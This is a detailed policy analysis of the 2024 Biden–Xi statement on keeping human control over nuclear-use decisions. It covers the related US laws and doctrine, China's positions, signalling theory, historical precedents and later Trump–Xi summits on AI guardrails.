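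The argument probably fails because the Lima statement is too vague. France, by contrast, had announced what it would stop doing and when. In the same judgments, the court warned that judges should narrowly interpret statements that limit a country's freedom of action. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2006 that only a clear and specific declaration binds the country that makes it.

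A 1986 judgment on the border between Burkina Faso and Mali is another obstacle to treating the statement as binding. Mali's president had told an interviewer that his country would accept the findings of a mediation commission. The judges held that this did not bind Mali, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to be bound. They reasoned that France had been in a different position because it was addressing the whole world and could only do so by declaration. Biden and Xi met in person after their officials had negotiated the wording, so they could have signed an agreement, but they did not.

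No court is likely to rule on whether the statement is binding. Neither country accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so both would have to agree to a case. Even if the statement were binding, it would impose only a narrow duty not to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine.

### The American rule of 2022

The main American rule on human control is two years older than the Lima statement. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's public account of its nuclear policy, the United States promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, quotes the rule in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a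 Glance*.

This rule covers much of what the Lima statement leaves out, including the assessment of a warning, the transmission of an order and a decision to stop. But what the rule requires at the early steps is hard to tell. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop", which the Arms Control Association also quotes, describes a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. That definition suits an armed drone but not a satellite network that reports a missile launch, which has no targets for an operator to authorise.

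A posture review is government policy, not law. Congress requires the Pentagon to produce one, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023) explains, but a new administration can replace its contents. The 2022 review replaced the 2018 guidance and cancelled a planned nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, but the cancellation did not last. The defence act signed in December 2025 authorised another $210 million for the missile and requires a limited deployment by September 2032, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

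The rule on human control has lasted better. In May 2026, according to the same Arms Control Association fact sheet, the Trump administration told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use. This is the 2022 rule with small changes. It no longer refers to "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions, but that may only be tidier drafting.

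The Trump administration has not published a formal posture review. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results on 5 August. They expected the review to recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, probably with shorter-range and less powerful weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports. They also said that declaratory policy, which is what the United States says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons, would stay the same. That is mildly reassuring about the rule on human control, but declaratory policy doesn't normally cover how the decision to use them is made.

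### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's national security memorandum on AI came out about three weeks before the Lima meeting. The nuclear prohibition that Nover reported is in an accompanying framework, which listed forbidden uses of AI by national security agencies, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The framework therefore turned the 2022 rule into an explicit restriction on how agencies could use AI.

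It is unclear whether the framework, including its nuclear prohibition, is still in force as of December 2026. The memorandum grew out of a 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. He also told officials to review actions taken under that order and to suspend or withdraw any that conflicted with his own policy. Even if the prohibition was withdrawn, the May 2026 report shows that the administration still accepted the principle behind it, although a sentence in a diplomatic report constrains agencies less than a list of things they must not do.

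### What Congress has enacted

Congress added its own provision to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, a yearly law that sets policy for the armed forces. According to the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024), the act became law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The timing alone does not show that Congress was putting the Lima statement into law, but Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position of Biden and China.

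The provision does not mention Lima or China, and it originated before the Biden–Xi statement. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*, a legal commentary, traces it to the version of the bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 2024. Encode, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the provision with members' staff on both chambers' armed services committees. Encode has an interest in taking credit, but its account also suggests a domestic origin.

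The operative sentence in the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards:

- the functioning of weapons systems
- the validation of messages from command authorities
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

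A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. Software that fired unless an officer stopped it would not meet that principle. Section 1638 is therefore stricter about what happens after the president decides than the Lima statement, which would let software replace the launch crews. Section 1638 also addresses the danger that AI could make it easier to forge an order.

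But section 1638 barely overlaps with the Lima statement. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Congress wrote about executing "decisions by the President" and seems to have assumed that the president would make them. Congress did not require human involvement in the steps that inform the decision either. In the same section, it welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks, while urging "particular care".

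Some descriptions of section 1638 overstate it. Mondaq describes it as affirming a human in the loop for actions that "inform and implement" the president's decisions, but the enacted text does not contain the phrase "in the loop" or mention informing. Encode calls it the first US policy on AI in NC3, but the 2022 review and the October memorandum had already set policy on this.

The US provision is also weak as law. Congress wrote "should not", called the passage a statement of policy, and included no penalty, funding cutoff or requirement to report on compliance. The first part is only a "sense of Congress", which lawmakers use to express an opinion.

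Congress has written much firmer rules on other nuclear matters. Every year since fiscal 2017, it has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based long-range missiles. The fiscal 2026 act made that minimum permanent, so only a new law can remove it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's overview of the act's nuclear provisions mentions none on AI, but it covers only those the Federation thought notable.

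### A ban on AI launch decisions

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. The prohibition has almost the same scope as the Lima statement and, if enacted, would make the American half of that statement enforceable for the US military.

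The Senate committee's draft ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons does not appear to come from the Biden–Xi statement. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties sought such a ban in 2023, the year before the statement. The committee's Republican majority accepted wider text on AI taken mostly from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, so under the draft, software could still select a missile's target as long as a person decided to launch it.

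The draft has moved slowly. On 14 July a Senate motion to take up the bill failed because it received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include limits on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. No final version appears to have become law since, and the two chambers could still drop the ban in negotiations.

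| American text | What people must do, or AI must not do | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | People take part in informing and executing the decision | Policy | Reaffirmed in May 2026 |
| Framework for the October 2024 memorandum | AI must not remove people from those steps | Instruction to agencies | Unclear |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out the decision | Statement of policy in an act | Enacted |
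| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | AI must not make the decision to launch | Would be a legal ban | Apparently not law |

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

These rules leave the American military a lot of room to use AI, and it intends to do so. General Cotton, Correll's predecessor, wanted AI to speed up human decisions, but he told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that it must never be allowed to make them. Strategic Command had therefore reached this view before the Lima statement in November.

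The hard questions concern the steps that Cotton was willing to speed up. The United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications systems, and its early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, as Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. She expects AI to affect how the military processes, checks and presents that information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that countries were already bringing AI into nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to manage the consequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is a campaigning organisation, and outsiders can't check how far the process has gone. But nothing in the American rules would prevent it, since a human can remain in the loop alongside almost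 any amount of software.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". For the United States, these might include a rule that officers must check satellite and radar data separately before anyone merges them, or a minimum standard for testing early-warning software. If the Pentagon has such rules, it has not made them public.

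### Chinese doctrine and white papers

China has published a general principle of human control over weapons, but apart from the Lima statement it seems to have published nothing that applies the principle specifically to nuclear weapons. China set out its latest views in a government white paper on arms control in November 2025. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, China wrote that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

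The white paper's wording hardly differs from that of China's 2021 position paper and its later submission to the UN on military AI, and China has never publicly listed the relevant systems. Nuclear weapons would be an obvious candidate, especially because preventing unauthorised actions is a basic purpose of nuclear command, but the sentence does not name them. A year after Lima, Beijing could easily have repeated the nuclear sentence in a formal policy statement, but it used the older, vaguer one for this passage.

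The Arms Control Association fact sheet, last reviewed in July 2026, also provides indirect evidence. For the United States, Russia and France, it cites their statements on human control in their national reports for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. For China, it cites only the Lima statement and the white paper. China also submitted a report, but its description of a centralised nuclear command only implies that senior leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and does not mention any software they may rely on.

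China's no-first-use policy, the best-known part of its published nuclear doctrine, limits when China may use nuclear weapons but leaves open who or what decides whether an enemy has used them first. A machine that fired only after detecting an enemy launch could comply with that policy while violating the Lima statement.

### China's move towards faster retaliation

How China confirms an attack is becoming more important because the country may be preparing to retaliate faster. The strongest evidence of this is its equipment, mainly the new silos and early-warning satellites.

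The evidence about plans is weaker. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's main research academy, discussed launching a counterstrike after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way but before they landed. This shows that Chinese strategists took the idea seriously and thought it compatible with no first use. But the textbook is not an order, and it is more than a decade old. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards such a posture, but this is partly an inference from China's equipment and from exercises such as the 2021 drill. The Pentagon also has a reason to emphasise Chinese capabilities when it asks Congress for money. It may still be right, since it has intelligence that academics cannot see.

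China is very likely building the ability to launch on warning. It is much less certain that Xi has adopted launch on warning as the normal plan, and there is hardly any public evidence about how much of the process China would automate.

None of this conflicts with the Lima statement as long as a Chinese leader gives the order. Researchers found the silo fields in 2021 and the drill took place the same year, so the trend was well under way before the Lima meeting. There is no sign that the statement slowed the trend or added a human check.

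### Did either country change anything?

There is fairly strong public evidence that the statement had no effect on US law or doctrine. The 2022 rule and the October memorandum came before it, section 1638 and the Senate draft have earlier domestic origins, and the Trump administration's 2026 report repeats the 2022 language instead of Lima's. A US government commission on AI had already recommended in January 2021 that major powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Lima statement looks like an American policy that China partly accepted, so it gave the United States little reason to rewrite its own rules.

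There is much less evidence about China, because Beijing does not publish its nuclear orders. The Central Military Commission could have issued a secret instruction on AI after the Lima meeting, or could have had one for years. The only visible change is that China's public statements now include one sentence about human control that specifically concerns nuclear weapons.

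## Is it more than a costless gesture?

Critics of the Lima statement argue that it is worth very little because it required no concessions from either president. Neither government intended to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the promise forbids nothing that either wanted to do. Nobody can check whether they are keeping it, and neither would face an obvious penalty for breaking it. Biden also had only nine weeks left in office when he made it.

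P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that it was "so easy" for Biden and Xi to agree because letting AI decide was something "they would never have considered anyway". Perry World House makes the same point more mildly, remarking that governments found such a scenario "relatively easy to disavow".

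### When is cheap talk informative?

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without any direct loss, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and a new employee, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. If Sally is able, she gains 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other. If she is less able, she gains 1 from the undemanding job and nothing from the demanding one. Either way she does best by telling the truth, so the company can believe her. But if the demanding job paid so well that even a less able Sally would gain 2 from it, she would claim to be able whatever the truth, and the company would learn nothing from her claim.

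Rival governments often have a similar reason to mislead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines a state deciding how much to take from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The threatened state can make an announcement first. If making it has no drawbacks, a weak state will say whatever a strong one would, and the aggressor will ignore it. An announcement is informative only if it has drawbacks that might deter a state that did not mean it.

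Fearon's reasoning about states that want to look tough also applies to Biden and Xi, who wanted to look safe. Suppose an American analyst thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Beijing secretly planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If a government with such a plan would affirm the sentence as readily as one without it, the analyst's estimate should still be 5 per cent after the Lima meeting. If it would be only half as likely to affirm the sentence, the estimate should fall to about 2.6 per cent. The change is small because the initial estimate was already low.

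Whether a government with such a plan would hesitate to affirm the sentence depends on why it wanted to automate. If it wanted to deter enemies with a machine certain to retaliate, it would want them to know about the machine, and affirming human control would defeat that purpose. But if it only wanted a backup in case its leaders died, it could build one secretly and affirm human control anyway. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the second possibility is realistic.

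*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. A leader can incur a cost up front or create one that they will suffer only if they back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Did Lima involve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Building a base to defend an ally | A little diplomatic effort, and perhaps friction with Russia |
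| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining that base | No |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking its word | A promise made in front of voters | Some damage to reputation, if anyone found out |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | A returnable deposit | No |

Tied hands is the only category of costly signal that fits the Lima statement reasonably well. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, includes public statements of AI policy in that category. But it also defines a costly signal as one whose sender suffers a loss if it breaks a promise, so being public is not enough to make a statement a costly signal.

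In Quek's experiments, signals with low sunk, instalment or tied-hands costs were no more credible than costless ones, and only high costs made them more credible. Experiments may be a poor guide to how governments judge one another, but if the same pattern holds for governments, the modest cost of the Lima statement would have done little to make it believable.

### Did either government give anything up?

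There is fairly good evidence that neither government planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published. None was for using AI in nuclear decisions, though a secret project might not appear in published requests. McGuire, the former Biden official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He says Pentagon officials found the idea weird and wondered, "Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the promise got into the 2022 posture review partly because they had "bigger fish to fry".

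MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that neither side's policy depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". This is probably right about adherence, but the differences between the Lima statement and the 2022 pledge suggest that they also negotiated the wording.

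McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but he thinks that once the weapons start flying, "all bets are off" and AI might even make later decisions to use them. The Lima wording contains no exception for later decisions, but if American planners share McGuire's view, they gave up very little by agreeing to it.

The best reply to this part of the critics' case is that governments' plans can change. Singer's argument that no political leader would give up the most important decision of their life is persuasive in peacetime, but fear of a sudden strike led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and new technology could revive that fear. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better sensors and AI will make it impossible to hide submarines, perhaps within five to ten years. A country that doubted its submarines would survive might find automatic retaliation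 more attractive. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms-control official on Biden's National Security Council, told the same podcast that he does not think submarines are close to becoming impossible to hide.

If automation might become tempting, the best time to promise not to do it is before anyone is tempted. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when American planners saw little military use for them. When American officials accused Russia in 2024 of developing such a weapon, which Russia denied, they could point to a rule that Moscow had accepted 57 years earlier. It is unclear whether the rule will stop Russia, and the Lima statement is a much weaker precedent than a treaty with a clear prohibition.

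### Nobody can check, and nobody will pay

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), published three weeks after the Lima meeting, states that there is "no simple way to verify" such commitments. Sullivan does not dispute this. He calls verification of AI "more vexing" than counting missiles, which have detectable signatures, because it involves counting algorithms and working out what each can do.

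This also weakens the tied-hands argument, because people can't punish a breach they don't know about. Even a known breach might not hurt Xi much at home. Fearon points out that a perfectly secure leader has no domestic audience to fear and must rely on international reputation or on costly actions. An American president is more exposed, and Singer thinks that even contemplating such a change would end an elected leader's career. But American voters would be just as angry if the Lima meeting had never happened.

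However, the critics' objections partly conflict. If no leader would ever hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, there is little need for checks or penalties. If checks are important, some government might be tempted to hand it over, so the promise rules out something a government might do. The critics could reply that temptation is unlikely today but possible later, which is reasonable but close to what the statement's defenders believe.

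Neither country wants the other's machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. This strong shared interest makes their promises easier to believe, but it also made them fairly easy to believe before Biden and Xi met in Lima.

### Does it matter that Biden was leaving?

The critics are right that Biden could not guarantee what would happen after he left office in January. But the American promise had been policy since 2022, and the Trump administration has since repeated it, so it did not depend on Biden staying.

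Xi, however, was staying in office and would have to answer for the statement, which matters more because China's position was the new part of it. Biden's departure may also have made the sentence easier for Xi to accept, because an outgoing administration had little time to demand a next step. This would explain some of the timing, but it also suggests that China did not expect to give up much by agreeing.

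### What did China's consent show?

Sullivan writes that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", especially on security, though he concedes that the statement sounds like an easy win. China's refusal in Seoul two months earlier, the long negotiation and the possible friction with Russia suggest that agreeing had some downside for China.

But annoying Russia could not reveal whether China would keep the promise, because it did not, in Fearon's terms, separate the sincere from the insincere. A government that secretly planned to automate its launches would have annoyed Russia just as much as a sincere one. So would a government that had no plans either way and wanted a pleasant summit. The statement could show only that China was willing to accept a little friction with Russia to reach an understanding with the United States on a nuclear subject.

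Sullivan says the statement was significant because it demonstrated that two rivals in AI "can engage in constructive risk management". In Lima he told reporters that the two governments were now "building a foundation" for work on nuclear risk and AI safety, according to the White House transcript. Signalling theory gives him some support. Fearon notes that cheap talk can matter in some bargaining, citing research in which it credibly shows a willingness to negotiate seriously.

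Vaddi makes a more modest claim than Sullivan. He wouldn't call the Lima statement an agreement, but he thinks that in the history of US–Chinese arms control, "you can call it a win" when the same sentence appears in two readouts. McGuire adds that the Chinese are "rarely willing to say anything on nuclear policy". Both men worked on the issue in government and have an interest in its success, but the record supports their view that getting the Lima sentence into both countries' readouts was progress. After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the American readout reported that they had agreed that a nuclear war should never be fought, and that both opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Chinese readout left this out.

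A shared sentence also helps officials. An American diplomat who wants to ask about AI in China's command system can begin with words Xi has already accepted, without first asking China to accept an American principle. A Chinese diplomat can use the same words against Washington. Saltini and Pan, who are critics of the statement, still want the United States and China to "build on" their commitment by agreeing on measurable safety targets.

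It is less clear that agreement on an easy case leads to agreement on harder ones. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* notes that keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons would be "far easier" to agree on than limits on other autonomous weapons. Armed forces want AI much more for drones and conventional targeting than for launching nuclear missiles, so success on the nuclear question may reveal very little about the harder ones. MacCarthy and Schonander see a more limited use for the Lima statement as a model. Each government could announce a precaution it already thinks wise, without asking for anything in return. That could produce more statements like Lima, but not a limit that either side would accept only if the other did too.

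### The Reagan–Gorbachev precedent

Defenders of the Lima statement can point to an earlier sentence that also limited no weapons. In November 1985, at the end of their first summit, in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using the line in speeches since 1982, so repeating it required almost no concession from him.

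The United States and the Soviet Union went on to make several nuclear agreements. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notifications about missiles. That December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 1991 they signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut their long-range forces.

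But most of this probably had other causes. Arms talks had resumed in March 1985, eight months before the summit. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 seems to have deepened his fear of nuclear war. The next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, broke down over American research on missile defence, even though both leaders had accepted the sentence a year earlier. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev dropped his demand, in February 1987, that the missile defence dispute be settled at the same time. Real Soviet concessions probably did more to win over American sceptics than the sentence did. Moscow let American inspectors into its missile bases, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops.

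The Geneva sentence also had two advantages over the Lima one. In the early 1980s, some American strategists believed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, while American planning documents referred to prevailing in one. Reagan and Gorbachev were therefore denying something each side suspected of the other. By contrast, even Sullivan saw no imminent risk of a handover to AI. Reagan and Gorbachev also gave their negotiators instructions. In the same joint statement, they called for faster progress in the arms talks, endorsed the principle of 50 per cent cuts in nuclear arms, and ordered a study of risk reduction centres. Biden and Xi attached no such instructions to their sentence.

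Later history suggests that the words can do little in worse political conditions. The leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states repeated the 1985 sentence in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders went on to make nuclear threats. The sentence gave Biden something to raise with Xi in Bali, but it did not obviously restrain Russia. Both episodes suggest that such a sentence is unlikely to make leaders want to reduce the danger, but can help those who already do, mainly by giving them something to quote to doubters at home and abroad.

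### Could an easy promise do harm?

Some critics worry that the statement is worse than useless. Saltini and Pan argue that commitments of this kind create a "false sense of security". They would rather have governments limit the probability of an accidental launch, for example to less than one in 10 million per year, whatever mixture of people and machines they use.

Saltini and Pan propose to estimate that probability with an event tree, a method from the safety regulation of nuclear power plants. An analyst starts with a possible fault, such as an AI system reporting missiles that do not exist, and multiplies the chances that each safeguard will fail to catch it. In an invented example, the system makes this error once a year, backup systems miss it one time in 1,000, and the people checking the data miss it one time in 100. The chance that both miss it is then one in 100,000 per year,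 which is 100 times the suggested limit. If officers trust the system so much that they miss one error in ten, the chance rises to one in 10,000. Saltini and Pan admit that nobody may be able to estimate the real numbers with confidence. But the calculation shows why they find a promise of human control insufficient, since people are one of several safeguards and the risk depends on how reliably each one catches errors.

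Some evidence suggests that governments use the principle to avoid harder questions. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, writes that the five largest nuclear powers have avoided talks on the danger by citing an informal consensus that humans will stay in the loop. He calls this "true but misleading", because the same countries use AI to detect threats and select targets. Waslekar runs a think tank that campaigns on the issue, and his account does not show that these governments would have held serious talks without this excuse.

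Singer also complains of distraction, but from different dangers. He thinks the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has taken research money and political attention that should go to arms races, misperception and faster weapons, such as manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which can evade sensors and could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. He does not think armed forces are putting AI into nuclear decisions, whereas Saltini and Pan fear its use in warning and planning. Strategic Command's stated plans for AI suggest that Saltini and Pan are closer to the truth on this point.

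American officials deliberately left early warning out of their preferred limit. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection. He thinks the Lima statement sets the limit in the right place. Whether that is reassuring depends on how well governments test the systems the limit allows.

There is little sign that the statement has made specialists complacent. Saltini and Pan almost immediately used it to argue for stricter rules. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls such statements "a step in the right direction" and then discusses the risks in early warning. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes a human in the loop as "necessary" but "insufficient". Politicians and the public are probably more at risk of complacency, because they are more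 likely to have read a headline about AI and nuclear weapons than a technical risk analysis. No survey appears to have tested this.

### What each view predicts

Critics and defenders would both expect later leaders to repeat the sentence, since repeating it requires nothing new of them. Repetition alone therefore can't show which side is right. The two sides differ more in what they would expect to happen if someone tried to add to the sentence.

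| View | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is an empty gesture | Governments repeat it but refuse to define it, extend it to warning systems or share information | A government accepts a real limit or cost in order to carry it out |
| The statement is a starting point | Negotiators cite it, and later texts keep its words while adding definitions or duties | Years of talks on AI or nuclear weapons pass without anyone building on it |
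| The statement is a distraction | Officials cite it when asked about AI in warning and planning, and set no rules for either | Its supporters use it to get such rules adopted |

A definition of "human control" would be one of the less demanding additions to the statement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop", and said this was holding back further rules. Kimball suggests more demanding additions. He wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent auditors to check their practices, and governments to install automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. A government that accepted any of these would be taking on a burden to make its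 promise believable.

The 1985 precedent offers a rough timetable, since Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty just over two years after they met in Geneva. By early December 2026, the same interval after the Lima meeting, the United States and China had no comparable treaty. That does not prove the critics right, since the two countries may need longer and had no arms talks under way when they began. But the defenders' case becomes harder to make with each year that neither country builds on the statement.

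## Have later leaders and other nuclear-armed states adopted the principle?

Donald Trump's administration has kept the American promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the Lima statement at any of their four meetings since Trump returned to office. They have spoken more generally about human control of AI, and one American official says they agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. No other nuclear-armed state has adopted the Lima wording, although several have made their own promises.

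### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025 at an air base in Busan, South Korea, mainly to talk about trade. China's account of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, along with combating telecom fraud and infectious disease, and did not connect it with weapons. Shortly before the meeting, Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

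At the first summit of 2026, held in Beijing in mid-May, the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The phrase probably meant something broader than it does in arms control, where "strategic stability" describes a situation in which no nuclear power has much reason to strike first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. When Xi explained the phrase in September, he spoke of cooperation, limited competition and manageable differences, and did not mention nuclear forces.

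Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two governments had no standard set of guardrails, and the closest thing to one was the Lima statement, which Trump did not mention.

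Academics differed on how much the Beijing summit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published an assessment that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Stanford's DigiChina project called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

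### The September state visit

Xi made a return visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. This must mean the first under Trump, because Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. People who believed that would have seen little reason for Beijing to offer concessions.

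By then the Trump administration was calling AI "super intelligence" (SI). On 24 September, the day of the main talks, Trump said SI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

China's account of the talks gives a different impression. 李 and 颜 (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, a report for Xinhua, wrote that Xi wanted the AI dialogue to continue, to cover both risks and benefits, and to help prevent misuse. Xi then said:

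> 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控

This means roughly that AI technology "must be kept under human control". The Business Times used the same phrase in its headline, *‘Under human control’* (2026). The verb 保持 ("keep" or "maintain") resembles the one in the Chinese version of the Lima statement, and it likewise assumes that humans already have control. But Xi was now talking about all AI technology, from chatbots to weapons, whereas in Lima the two presidents had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could tightly supervise every civilian AI system without saying who decides to launch a missile.

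The visit had two practical results on AI. One was the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, a series of official talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gave the same deadline for the "next exchange", which suggests that the governments counted the earlier meeting as the first. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

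The other result was an agreement to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts considered the steps important because the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

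Either arrangement could matter more in a nuclear crisis than another statement about human control. If a faulty program reported an attack that wasn't happening, a quick call might correct the error before anyone had to decide how to respond. But it isn't clear that the incident channel would cover such a case. A government might call if it treated a fault in its warning system as an AI incident or a military matter, but not if it treated the fault as a secret.

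The September results also show that Trump's public remarks are a poor guide to what his officials will accept. He had said he wanted to leave SI where it was, but two days later both governments announced the new channel.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The site seems to have translated at least some of its material back into English, so these may not be Trump's exact words.

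Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's concern about innovation with Xi's call for human control. Trump's two sets of remarks are compatible if he wanted a few basic limits but no regulator, though he did not name any of the limits.

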